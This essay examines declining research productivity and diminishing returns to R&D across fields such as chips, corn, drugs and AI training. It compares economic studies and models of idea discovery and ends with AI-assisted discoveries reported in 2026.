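The most thorough attempt to separate the two steps is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). It links American patents to confidential Census Bureau records covering nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021, to test whether R&D still produces patents and whether patents still go along with growth.

They counted ideas in three ways: the number of patents granted, the number of times other firms' patents cite them within five years, and the number of "breakthrough" patents. Breakthrough patents are those in the top 5 percent of all patents since 1836 on a score that is higher when a patent's text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

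| Measure | Late 1970s and early 1980s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per dollar of R&D, after inflation (index) | 1.0 | about 1.5 |
| Percentage rise in a firm's patents with 1 percent more R&D | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Extra growth in sales per worker when a firm's stock of patents grows 10 points faster | 1.2 points | 3.7 points |

Citations and breakthrough patents per R&D dollar also ended the period higher than they began. Breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom, fell steeply afterwards and have started to recover.

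Earlier studies found a decline because of the firms they covered. Among firms listed on the stock market, patents per R&D dollar were slightly lower at the end of the period than at the start. But listed firms' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent over that time. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, as the share from firms in software, professional services and wholesale trade grew.

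Growth slowed for reasons firms' own patents do not capture. Firms with patents make up less than 1 percent of all firms but account for a large part of American sales growth. Their combined sales growth adds up to 70 percentage points over 1977–2017. Fort and colleagues estimate that 19 of these points came from patents, 26 from hiring and 25 from everything else. Patents contributed between 1 and 4 points in every five-year period. The contribution from everything else was 8 points in 1982–1987 but slightly negative from 2007 to 2017.

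### Are patents a fair count of ideas?

Firms keep some inventions secret, and they may have patented a larger share of their inventions after American courts made patents easier to defend in the 1980s and made many software patents possible in the 1990s. Fort and colleagues reply that a fall in patent quality would have weakened the link between patents and growth, and that the link did not weaken.

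The paper's citation and breakthrough measures also help, since many trivial patents would not raise them. But the evidence on quality is mixed. According to Asterisk, the 2025 version of the paper found that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen. Asterisk's interpretation is that markets reward inventions less, but the fall could also mean that inventions became less useful.

Fort and colleagues estimated how many patents the average firm produced in each period after accounting for its research, using 18 combinations of firms, research measures and patent measures. The estimate fell significantly in only two of the 18, but one of those two is the most obvious comparison, between patents granted and R&D spending. In that version, patents rose much less than the firms' R&D would have predicted, which supports Bloom and colleagues.

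The two papers also define research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by research spending, while Bloom and colleagues divide the percentage growth of technology by research effort. In Romer's equation, the number of new ideas per researcher rises in proportion to the number of ideas that already exist. The US patent office had issued about 4 million patents by the late 1970s and nearly 9 million by the mid-2010s, so the stock roughly doubled. A 1.5-fold rise in patents per R&D dollar therefore becomes a fall of about a quarter when new patents are counted as a percentage of the stock.

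That fall is small, and a different deflator might remove it. Fort and colleagues corrected R&D for consumer prices. Dividing by skilled wages instead, as Bloom and colleagues do, would make research effort grow more slowly. By this measure research has come close to Romer's prediction since 1977, which supports Fort and colleagues much more strongly than the simple ratio does. The puzzle then becomes why the national stock of patents has grown faster over the period while productivity has not.

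Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. Their estimates link a firm's growth to its own patents, so any benefit from other firms' inventions is counted under "everything else", the part that declined. In Romer's model, such spillovers are the main reason that ideas produce lasting growth. If they have weakened, ideas may be as easy to find as before while each one contributes less to the economy as a whole. Fort and colleagues did not measure spillovers directly, and the decline could have other causes, such as American firms moving production and the related sales abroad.

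### Rising effort under either explanation

Growth per dollar of research has fallen even on Fort and colleagues' figures. Real R&D spending nearly tripled over their period, but the growth they attribute to patents shows no upward trend. Part of their explanation is that their estimates link a firm's sales growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock. A firm that raises its R&D gets more new patents, but its stock does not necessarily grow by a higher percentage. This is close to Bloom and colleagues' claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

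The economists Neves and Sequeira pooled published estimates of the idea production function in two meta-analyses. They found that existing knowledge helps researchers produce more, but less than proportionally, so β is above zero. They also found that researchers duplicate much of each other's work, with λ well below 1.

The size of the decline depends heavily on how much research is duplicated. If λ were as low as 0.2, a 23-fold rise in research effort would count as only about a 1.9-fold rise (23^0.2 ≈ 1.9), and research productivity would have fallen only about threefold since the 1930s, instead of 41-fold. But duplication also makes extra researchers less useful, so a country still needs rapidly growing effort to sustain the same growth.

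The ratio λ/β, the returns to research, is the more useful number for forecasting. TFP has grown roughly a third as fast as research effort since the 1930s, so the ratio is about a third however much duplication there is. If that relationship continues and growth in research effort slows from 4.3 percent a year to 1 percent, TFP growth would eventually settle at about 0.3 percent a year. If Fort and colleagues are right about spillovers, a government could also raise growth by helping firms use each other's ideas, without paying for more research.

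## How the cases compare

Input grew exponentially in all nine cases, but output followed several patterns. The last column of the table gives β or r where the data allow an estimate.

| Case | Input and its growth | Output and its growth | Shape of output | β or r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors, 1971–2014 | Research effort, 7% a year | Transistors per chip, 35% a year | Exponential | β = 0.2 |
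| Corn, 1969–2009 | Seed research effort, 8% a year | Yield, 1.8 bushels per acre a year | Linear | β = 7.2 |
| New drugs, from 1970 | Research effort, 5% a year to 2014 | Approvals, 20–30 a year to 2010, 48 a year since 2021 | Running total linear, then faster | None |
| Healthcare, from 1950 | Spending per person, 4% a year to 2000 | Life expectancy, 1.8 years a decade to 2010, 0.2 since | Linear, then nearly flat | None |
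| Three-day weather forecasts, 1972–2017 | Computing power, about 50% a year | Temperature error, 0.6°F less each decade | Roughly linear | None |
| AI training | Computing power, 4.3-fold a year | ECI, 16.6 points a year; time horizon, 3- to 10-fold a year | Linear or exponential, depending on the measure | None |
| AI research | Research effort, about 3-fold a year | Algorithmic efficiency, about 3-fold a year | Exponential | r ≈ 1 (0.4 to 2.1) |
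| Solar modules | Cumulative capacity, 27% a year | Price, down 10% a year | Exponential | None (w = 0.43) |
| US economy, 1930s–2014 | Research effort, 4.3% a year | TFP, about 1.5% a year and slowing | Close to linear since 1947 | β = 3.4 |

### Which cases fit the phrase

Corn yields and three-day temperature forecasts fit "linear returns on exponential investment" literally. American life expectancy and the running total of approved drugs also did until about 2010. American total factor productivity has come close since 1947.

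Chips, solar panels and AI algorithms fit the pattern of linear returns on exponential investment only when output is measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a much weaker result, because output growing at any steady percentage rate would fit. The number of transistors on a chip rose as roughly the fifth power of research effort, while the number of solar panels a dollar buys rises as about the 0.43 power of cumulative production. Output grows more slowly than input only for solar.

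AI training shows linear or exponential progress, depending on the measure. The ECI rises by a steady number of points, but its scale is logarithmic by design, and time horizons grow exponentially over the same years. OpenAI's pretraining loss fits neither pattern, because it began falling about seven times as fast in 2026.

Some cases do not fit the pattern of linear returns on exponential investment. Since 2010, yearly drug approvals have roughly doubled, while the industry's research spending has risen by less. Over the same period, American life expectancy has nearly stopped rising, although health spending has kept growing. Clancy points out that research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods while their yields kept growing at a steady rate, as Romer's equation predicts. Clancy also notes that productivity growth per researcher in German information services was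 higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before, and that the decline Miyagawa and Ishikawa found for Japanese industry as a whole was not statistically significant.

### Where β can be compared

Corn can be ranked against chips because each β rests on percentage growth, which is the same in any unit.

Life expectancy rises by years instead of by a percentage, so the same calculation depends on the unit of time. In steady conditions β equals the growth of input divided by the growth of output. American health spending per person grew 4.4 percent a year from 1950 to 2000, and life expectancy rose 0.17 years a year. Dividing one by the other gives a different answer for each unit:

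| Unit of life expectancy | Gain per year | Spending growth divided by gain |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Years | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Decades | 0.017 | 2.6 |

Healthcare's β would be a tenth of that for chips if health gains were measured in months, level with it in years, and close to that of the whole economy in decades. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues instead report how long research productivity takes to halve, which doesn't depend on the unit used for health gains. The halving time ranges from 7 years for breast cancer, counting papers on clinical trials, to 116 years for all cancers, counting every paper. But it also depends on how fast research effort grew, as the chip figures show, so it is a poor measure of how steeply returns diminish.

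Even among outputs that grow by percentages, β depends on what the analyst measures. If one measure equals another raised to the power p, it grows p times as fast and its β is 1/p as large. For example, the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size rises with the square of the reduction in their width, so an engineer who tracked width instead of number would find half the growth rate and a β of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

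That would still leave chips far below the economy's 3.4, so only large gaps in β are informative. Among publicly traded companies, Bloom and colleagues find a β of 0.9 when they measure output by market value, 1.1 by sales and 1.8 by number of employees. For single crops, counting only seed research, their estimates run from 2.5 for cotton to 7.2 for corn. Adding crop protection research lowers the estimate for corn to 4.5 and for cotton to −0.9.

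The estimate of r also depends on how it is calculated. If λ is 1, r is 1/β, which is 0.14 for corn. Dividing output growth by effort growth gives 0.18 instead, because growth in corn yields slowed over the period.

### One test score on four scales

Suppose an AI model answers 50 percent of a test's questions correctly. With ten times the computing power it answers 73 percent, and with a hundred times, 88 percent. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

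ln(0.50/0.50) = 0

ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1

ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2

| Scale | Start | 10 times the computing power | 100 times | Change at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 73% | 88% | +23 points, then +15 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1, then +1 |
| Odds | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.7-fold, then 2.7-fold |
| Wrong answers | 50% | 27% | 12% | Down 46%, then down 56% |

All four rows describe the same model taking the same test. Measured by the share of right answers, the returns look worse than logarithmic, because the second tenfold increase adds less than the first. In log-odds the returns are exactly logarithmic, and in odds they follow a power law with an exponent of 0.43. Measured by wrong answers, the returns seem to improve, because each tenfold increase removes a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

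The measured gains from corn research also depend on the unit. According to Clancy, a corn plant in Iowa produced about as much grain in 2020 as in 1963. Yields per acre more than doubled because farmers planted more than twice as many plants on each acre.

### Choosing a scale

A scale suits a question when equal steps on it are worth about the same to the people who use the result. Bushels per acre suits questions about grain supply, because ten more bushels feed as many people when the yield is 170 as when it was 70. Yield per plant does not, because land limits a harvest far more than the number of plants does. Equal gains in lives saved or years of life are also worth the same, at least roughly.

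The right scale for error rates depends on how people use the answers. If every wrong answer takes the same effort to fix, the number of wrong answers matters, and cutting the error rate from 12 percent to 2 percent saves five times as much effort as cutting it from 2 percent to zero. In a task with 100 steps that must all go right, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.003 percent when the error rate per step is 10 percent, 37 percent when it is 1 percent, and 90 percent when it is 0.1 percent. For that kind of work, it is more useful to measure progress in tenfold cuts in errors than in percentage points.

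Dollars allow comparisons between fields, because a company can weigh a dollar earned from chips against a dollar spent on research. But prices also respond to competition and demand, as they did when solar manufacturers sold below cost. Comparing prices over time also requires a product that stays the same, and Farmer and Lafond call finding such invariant units a problem throughout technological forecasting. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is one of their better examples, although the cost of making power cleaner and safer has affected its price. Televisions are a worse example, because the sets improved greatly while the data record only what a set cost. Farmer and Lafond write that removing every questionable series would have left them with little data.

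Other scales are largely conventions. A given gap in Elo points always corresponds to the same expected score in a contest. Gaps on the ECI have a less definite meaning, because they depend on the curve that Epoch AI assumes between ability and test scores. A different curve would stretch some gaps and shrink others, even if it left the order of the models almost unchanged. The steady growth of 16.6 points a year is therefore partly a result of that assumption.

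Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, another comment on Bloom and colleagues' paper, raises the same question about the scale used for chips and crops, asking why it should be the benchmark. Clancy's answer is that people care about the pace they are used to, whether that is computers doubling in speed every few years or a couple more bushels per acre each year. This answer is useful for planning a research budget, because in most of the nine cases keeping up the usual pace has taken more and more input. But it doesn't help rank the cases, because the usual pace is measured in a different unit in each one.

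### How these cases came to be studied

Bloom and colleagues considered many cases but kept only the few with a usable record of research input. Such records tend to exist for large, successful industries, and success affects how much money an industry attracts.

If research effort grows 7 percent a year in two fields, one with a β of 0.2 and the other with a β of 7, the formula g_A = g_S/β gives output growth of 35 percent a year in the low-β field and 1 percent in the high-β field. After ten years the low-β field has improved 33-fold and the high-β field by about 10 percent. Unless buyers value small gains very highly, as they do for staple crops, funders will stop raising the high-β field's budget, and economists will have no record of exponentially growing investment there to study. Bloom and colleagues suggest that β may be large for aeroplane speed and perhaps education.

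The fields that economists study therefore probably have lower βs than most, so returns may diminish more steeply in many neglected fields. But selection exaggerates the fall in research productivity. That fall is the growth in effort minus any growth in the rate of progress, so it tends to be largest where funding grew fastest.

Bloom and colleagues began with 15,128 listed firms that had reported research spending since 1980. Using sales as the measure of output, they could compare two decades for 1,712 firms, three decades for 469 and all four for only 149, about 1 percent of the original sample. Research productivity fell 3.9-fold, 9.2-fold and 40-fold in these groups. The average fall from one decade to the next was between three- and fourfold in each group, so firms that lasted longer did not have a very different record.

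Excluding firms whose sales had not grown made more difference. When Bloom and colleagues replaced every growth rate below 1 percent a year with 1 percent, the three-decade sample rose from 469 to 986 firms, and the fall in research productivity shrank from 9.2-fold to 7.9-fold. When they also capped the growth rates of an equal number of the fastest-growing firms, it shrank to 6.0-fold. The exclusion accounts for some of the decline, but most of it remains.

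### Performance-curve databases and an unbiased sample

The Santa Fe Institute hosts the Performance Curve Database, which covers a much wider range of technologies. Nagy and colleagues used a series only if it had at least ten years of unbroken cost and production figures for a product that kept the same function, which excludes technologies abandoned sooner. They also note that yearly production rarely falls much for any technology in the database, so it contains few declining industries.

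Farmer and Lafond's sample, drawn mostly from this database, is less varied than its size suggests. Of the 53 technologies they kept, 39 are chemicals or metals in the "chemical" category. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so the sample has little information on how the costs of those chemicals have changed since.

The median technology among the 53 became about 7 percent cheaper each year. Costs fell by more than 30 percent a year for only five: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The best-known examples of rapid progress are among these five. The next fastest, polyester fibre, became about 11 percent cheaper a year.

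American corn is one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped because their costs had not clearly fallen. Its price fell about 2 percent a year over 34 years, but it varied so much that the fall could have been due to chance. A sample limited to technologies with clearly falling prices would therefore leave out the crop whose yields rose most.

An unbiased sample would start from a list drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as every product in an industrial census from 1960. Researchers would then track effort and output for each product, including those that companies abandoned. Nobody has built such a sample, and for many products the research figures probably no longer exist.

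Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, come closest to covering output across all technologies. They used American patents to estimate yearly improvement rates for nearly all definable technologies, which avoids the need for a long price record. But the rates are not direct measurements, and the data omit unpatented inventions. Neither their data nor the cost databases include research effort, so neither can be used to estimate β. The Census records that Fort and colleagues linked to patents include research spending, but they track firms rather than technologies.

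## Why returns diminish

Differences in scale and the choice of cases explain some of the variation between fields, but most fields have still needed more and more effort to make progress. Economists and engineers have proposed several causes, and because their effects multiply, a few modest causes could together produce a large fall in research productivity.

### Low-hanging fruit

The most popular explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the United States had used up its low-hanging fruit, including free land and a burst of major inventions. Robert Gordon similarly argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electric light, running water and the car transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that could happen only once.

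On this account, returns fall as a field matures, however well managers run its laboratories. The usual evidence for this is circular, and Scannell and Bosley made this objection about drugs. A mathematical version of the account gives firmer predictions.

### Research as a search

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) treats each new idea as a random draw from a fixed pool of possible techniques. Researchers cannot tell in advance which ideas are easy. Producers use only the best technique found so far, so discovery gets harder as each success raises the standard that the next idea has to beat.

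After K draws from a pool of ideas, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in K, whatever the pool contains. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) compares this to temperature records in Palo Alto. If the climate stays the same, the chance that today is the hottest of K days is 1/K. The size of each improvement depends on the pool's upper tail, meaning how common extremely good ideas are.

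Suppose that the value of an idea follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so the chance that a draw exceeds z is e^(−z). The expected best of K draws is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln(K) + 0.58

The average record is about 2.9 after 10 draws, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.3. A new record exceeds the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was, but the wait for a new record grows in proportion to the number of draws already made.

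A Pareto distribution has a fatter tail, so a few values are enormous, as with wealth. The chance that a draw exceeds z is z^(−a), and the best of K draws grows in proportion to K^(1/a). In the table, a is 2, and two other pools have thinner tails.

| Pool of ideas | Best of 10 draws | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Effect of ten times the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 | Gap to the maximum shrinks about tenfold |
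| Bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | Adds less each time |
| Exponential (average 1) | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | Adds about 2.3 |
| Pareto (a = 2) | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56 | Multiplies by about 3.2 |

If research effort grows exponentially, so does the total number of ideas drawn. Progress is then linear if the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, as it has been for corn yields and American productivity, but exponential if quality follows a Pareto distribution.

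The Pareto case also reproduces the idea production function. If researchers make S draws a year, the best technique, A = K^(1/a), grows at the rate S/(a·K). Since K = A^a,

growth rate of A = (1/a)·A^(−a)·S

which is the standard function with β equal to a. On this reading, β measures how rare the best ideas are. Corn's β of 7.2 implies a thin tail. The β of 0.2 for chips implies a tail so fat that the average draw would be infinitely good, which suggests that chip makers were not making independent draws from a fixed pool. More likely, each generation of chips helped engineers design the next.

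Kortum built the model to explain why the number of American researchers had grown so much while patents stayed flat and productivity rose steadily. In the published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), he concluded that steady productivity growth required a Pareto pool. Research keeps expanding in the model because a growing population makes each patent more valuable. Without population growth, people eventually stop doing research and progress ends.

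Kortum's model fits the trends in research and productivity better than it fits the share of labour devoted to research. When Kortum chose parameters to match the growth of research and productivity, the model predicted a larger share than the actual one. Parameters that matched the actual share implied that industrial research caused only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth.

### Combining old ideas

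Charles Jones asks whether growth needs a pool of ideas whose quality follows a Pareto distribution. In his model, ideas are recipes made from ingredients. If each ingredient can be included or left out, N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number.

If recipe values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of the 2^N recipes that N ingredients can make is worth about 0.69·N. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the best is worth about 7.5 on average. Twenty make about a million, and the best is worth about 14.4. The best recipe's value therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients, and if that number grows exponentially, so does productivity.

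Combining ingredients restores exponential growth but not Romer's equation, because the number of ingredients still grows steadily only if research does. A constant number of researchers drawing one idea at a time can produce exponential growth only if the pool of ideas has a far fatter tail than a Pareto distribution. Jones works out this case but considers it unrealistic, partly because it implies far more inequality between firms than exists.

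Kortum's model predicts a constant number of patents each year if each patent is a new record, because the number of draws and the difficulty of setting a record rise together. Jones's model predicts that the number rises with research effort and that each patent makes a smaller proportional improvement. The United States granted its inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts, but 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law explain part of the rise, but the number of breakthrough patents grew more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.

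Jones's model can also reconcile the steady ratio of patents to R&D that Fort and colleagues found with the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. In its simplest version, patents per researcher stay constant while β is 1. The estimate of β for the American economy is above 3, so matching that estimate would require either a thinner tail or ingredients that get harder to find.

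Researchers cannot test 2^N recipes one by one. The economist George Akerlof reportedly remarked that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. Jones replies that people can discard such ideas at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. The model also assumes that recipes sharing most of their ingredients have unrelated values, which is hard to believe.

The result also depends on how the values of ideas in the pool are distributed. If the logarithm of an idea's value follows a bell curve, the distribution has a fatter tail than an exponential one, and combining ideas produces explosive growth. If the values follow a Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans and which has a far thinner tail than a bell curve, combining ideas produces only linear growth. Nobody can observe the pool directly, so researchers choose a distribution mostly by how well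 it fits past growth.

### The burden of knowledge

Discovery may also get harder because researchers have more to learn first. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that people are born knowing nothing, so each discovery adds to what a newcomer must learn to reach the frontier.

As knowledge accumulates, researchers can study for longer, which shortens their working lives, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. Benjamin Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. To find inventors' ages, he matched names and postcodes to a public website of birth dates, which gave a unique result for about 56,000 people.

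- Age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technology categories.
- Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next.

Benjamin Jones compared fields by the depth of knowledge behind their patents, which he measured by counting the patents each one cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In deeper fields, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but age at first invention hardly differed. His explanation is that people choose careers partly by income. Fewer people would enter a field that required much more schooling for the same pay, so inventors in all fields end up studying for about as long, and those in deeper fields specialise more.

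Other causes could produce the same trends. Cheaper travel and communication make large teams easier to run, and the inventors with known ages were not a random sample. The trends are also too small to explain the whole fall in research productivity. Teams grew by 35 percent over 24 years, while economy-wide research productivity fell 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. If patents stayed equally valuable, larger teams could explain about half of that fall. They could explain far less of the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips.

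### Crowding and weaker recruits

Adding researchers can lower productivity even if ideas are no harder to find. Suppose 10 teams each choose at random among 10 promising drug candidates. On average they test 6.5 different ones, because some teams make the same choice. Twenty teams would test 8.8, so doubling the effort tests only 35 percent more candidates. A λ below 1 represents this duplication. Duplication depends on how many people are working at the same time, while the depletion of a pool depends on how much researchers have already found.

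Rapid hiring can also lower the average ability of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, as researchers' share of the workforce roughly tripled. They infer ability from earnings. People who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are weaker than average. Most of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education, since researchers make up a smaller share of graduates than in 1960.

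Economy-wide research productivity fell about eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. A halving of researchers' average ability would leave a fourfold fall to explain, but the wage adjustment already captures some of that halving, so the remaining fall is larger. The halving matters more for forecasts than for explaining the past, because average ability stops falling once research stops growing as a share of the workforce. When Ekerdt and Wu allow for this, their predicted long-run growth rate rises by half a percentage point, to 1.85 times what it would otherwise be.

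The estimate depends heavily on the model, since detailed earnings data begin only in the 1990s. Some independent evidence is consistent with the estimate. When Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes after 2002, the average IQ of new students fell substantially. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu report that American scientists and engineers in a younger survey cohort scored lower on tests than those in an older one, while other workers' scores did not fall.

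Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also drew about 43 percent fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that a growing burden of knowledge could explain part of this difference. The test scores are better evidence of weaker recruits, because having more to learn before reaching the frontier would not lower them.

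### Interdependent parts

A fixed pool does not explain why some technologies improve much faster than others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, traced the difference to how the parts of a product depend on one another. In their model, each of a product's many parts affects the cost of several others. An engineer picks a part at random and tries a new version, which gives every part it affects a new random cost. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of those parts falls.

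If a part affects nothing else and new costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a trial succeeds with probability c, where c is the current cost. A success halves the cost on average. The expected saving per trial is therefore c × c/2, and cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of trials. When a change affects d parts including itself, all d costs have to work out together, and the chance of success shrinks roughly as c^d. In the long run,

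cost = constant × (number of trials)^(−1/(γ·d))

where γ measures how hard a single part is to improve and equals 1 for evenly spread costs. This is the experience curve, if the number of trials grows with cumulative output.

When γ is 1, each doubling of trials cuts cost by 50 percent if d is 1, 21 percent if d is 3, and 7 percent if d is 10. The 21 percent figure is close to the learning rates of lithium-ion cells and space launch. Solar's exponent of 0.43 corresponds to a d of about 2.3. The number of parts does not affect the long-run rate.

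In real designs, some parts are more interconnected than others, and the part that improves most slowly eventually makes up most of the cost. Progress then comes in rare jumps, when an engineer improves that part.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the idea on 27 technologies whose performance improved by between 3 and 65 percent a year. Engineers have mapped which parts depend on each other for only a few products, so Basnet and Magee instead counted six words in patents that tend to signal conflicts between parts. For example, one patent describes a seal needed to "prevent" a capacitor's liquid from leaking onto neighbouring components. Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation was 0.56, which accounts for about a third of the variation, a respectable result for such a rough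 measure.

The engineer Daniel Whitney's work, which Basnet and Magee draw on, suggests that chips did so well because they process information at very low power, which lets designers isolate components from one another. Engines and other high-power machines need closely matched parts, and their side effects, such as heat, grow with the power. Technologies may also become more complex as they age. *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies* tracks 655 technologies through their patents and finds that median complexity rose in most years between 1980 and 2015.

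### Physical ceilings

Some limits come from physics, such as the 29.4 percent maximum efficiency of silicon solar cells. In the first row of the search table, where the pool has a best possible idea, the first 100 draws get 99 percent of the way to it, and the next 900 add less than one percentage point.

Progress towards a limit often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential early on and flattens later. *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that such curves can describe transistor performance. A good fit does not identify the cause of the flattening, since rising costs can also flatten a curve. Before it bends, an S-curve is very hard to distinguish from an exponential, so past data alone rarely show where the limit is.

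Physical limits cannot explain the 18-fold rise in chip research effort between 1971 and 2014, because transistor counts kept growing at the same rate throughout. They better explain the small gains of recent chip generations. But a physical limit usually applies to one design, and engineers can get past it by switching to another, as they do when they stack several materials in a solar cell.

### Firms and markets

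Companies sometimes research and patent variations of their own products to keep rivals out, and this spending counts as research effort even if no better product results. Kortum recognised that a patent owner might keep searching in the same line to block competitors, but left this out of the model for simplicity.

Defensive research lowers measured productivity only while its share of all research is rising. If that share rose from zero to half, measured research productivity would halve. For defensive research to explain the whole fall in chip research productivity, its share would have to rise by about the same implausible amount that Clancy calculated for research with aims other than density.

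Good ideas may also have become harder to sell. Asterisk points out that national productivity is an average weighted by market share, so it depends on whether the best firms grow. Suppose two firms of equal size have productivity of 100 and 150, for an average of 125. If both improve by 10 percent but the weaker firm's market share rises to 70 percent, the average rises to only 126.5, a gain of about 1 percent.

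Something similar seems to have happened in the United States. Decker and colleagues, whom Asterisk cites, found that the average firm's productivity kept growing as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attribute almost all of the decline in business dynamism to lagging firms failing to catch up with the leaders. Asterisk says the reason is unclear and suggests market power, regulation and weaker financing as possible causes.

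This account fits the national productivity slowdown much better than it fits the individual technologies. The number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on who sells it. Slow adoption could hold down average corn yields, but it could produce a 52-fold fall only if farmers had ignored most of the new seed for 40 years.

### New tools and new ground

The explanations so far all describe forces that make discovery harder over time, but discoveries also help later researchers. The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that if depletion were the only force, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries still to make. Instead, growth has sped up over most of history.

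The long acceleration shows that depletion has not been strong enough to stop growth, but each researcher's job did not necessarily become easier, because the number of people looking for ideas also grew enormously.

Kortum suggested that, in the search model, general knowledge could shift the whole pool towards better ideas, making a draw worth more. Charles Jones instead treats discoveries as new ingredients for later inventions. The smartphone, for example, required the telephone, radio and semiconductors. He cites evidence that over 80 percent of the technologies ever developed still appear in new patents, and that the share of American patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades.

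New tools can postpone a limit on progress without removing it. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes a simulation in which knowledge reduces the effort needed for both learning and discovery. Progress accelerated at first but then levelled off, because each generation still needed some effort to learn what the last one knew.

Progress in a single technology may slow even while new tools keep the whole economy growing. Bloom and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Research productivity rose slightly across the economy in the 1990s, when computers and the internet spread, even though it was falling in corn and computer chips.

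### Discoveries in 2026

AI models are the newest such tool. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the pace of public discovery since January 2026.

| Series | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by June 24 |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by August 5 |
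| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by August 4 |
| New preprints in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year | No clear change |
| Gurobi, software for scheduling and planning problems | 0.6 to 13 percent faster each year, 2022–2025 | No release yet |

Security flaws rose most sharply. Mathematics seemed to speed up, but the number of preprints is a poor measure of discoveries, and AI had helped solve only three problems from well-known lists. None of the seven series on algorithms showed a clear change.

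Results since August strengthen the case for mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, making it the second of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium problems to be solved, more than 20 years after the first. In October OpenAI published AI-generated methods for the Fourier transform and for multiplying integers that need very slightly fewer steps than the long-standing n log n (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). METR's algorithm series cover neither the Fourier transform nor integer multiplication.

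The pattern up to August fits the search model fairly well. Cheap extra attempts should help most where few people have looked, as in the large body of old code that had never had a thorough security review, and least where contributors have tried thousands of ideas, as with Stockfish. Between 1969 and 1990, mathematicians cut the exponent that describes the cost of multiplying large matrices from 2.81 to 2.38, but six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024.

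METR lists other possible reasons for the differences. Companies have spent heavily on looking for security flaws, AI may be better at that work, and AI developers probably keep their best algorithms secret. The extra flaws may also matter less. The number of known flaws rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number that attackers had used rose 10 percent. However, attacks can lag discovery by months or years.

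The search model implies that the boom in reports of flaws in older programs should fade. If cURL has a limited number of flaws, reports will peak and then fall even as AI improves, unless programmers add new flaws as fast as others find them.

All of these series cover problems where a computer or a short check can confirm the answer, so they cannot be used to test the prediction in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. Ordinary research papers show less change. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that preprints contain no more figures, tables or theorems than before language models spread in late 2022. Output per author has risen, but mostly because of larger teams.

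### Telling the explanations apart

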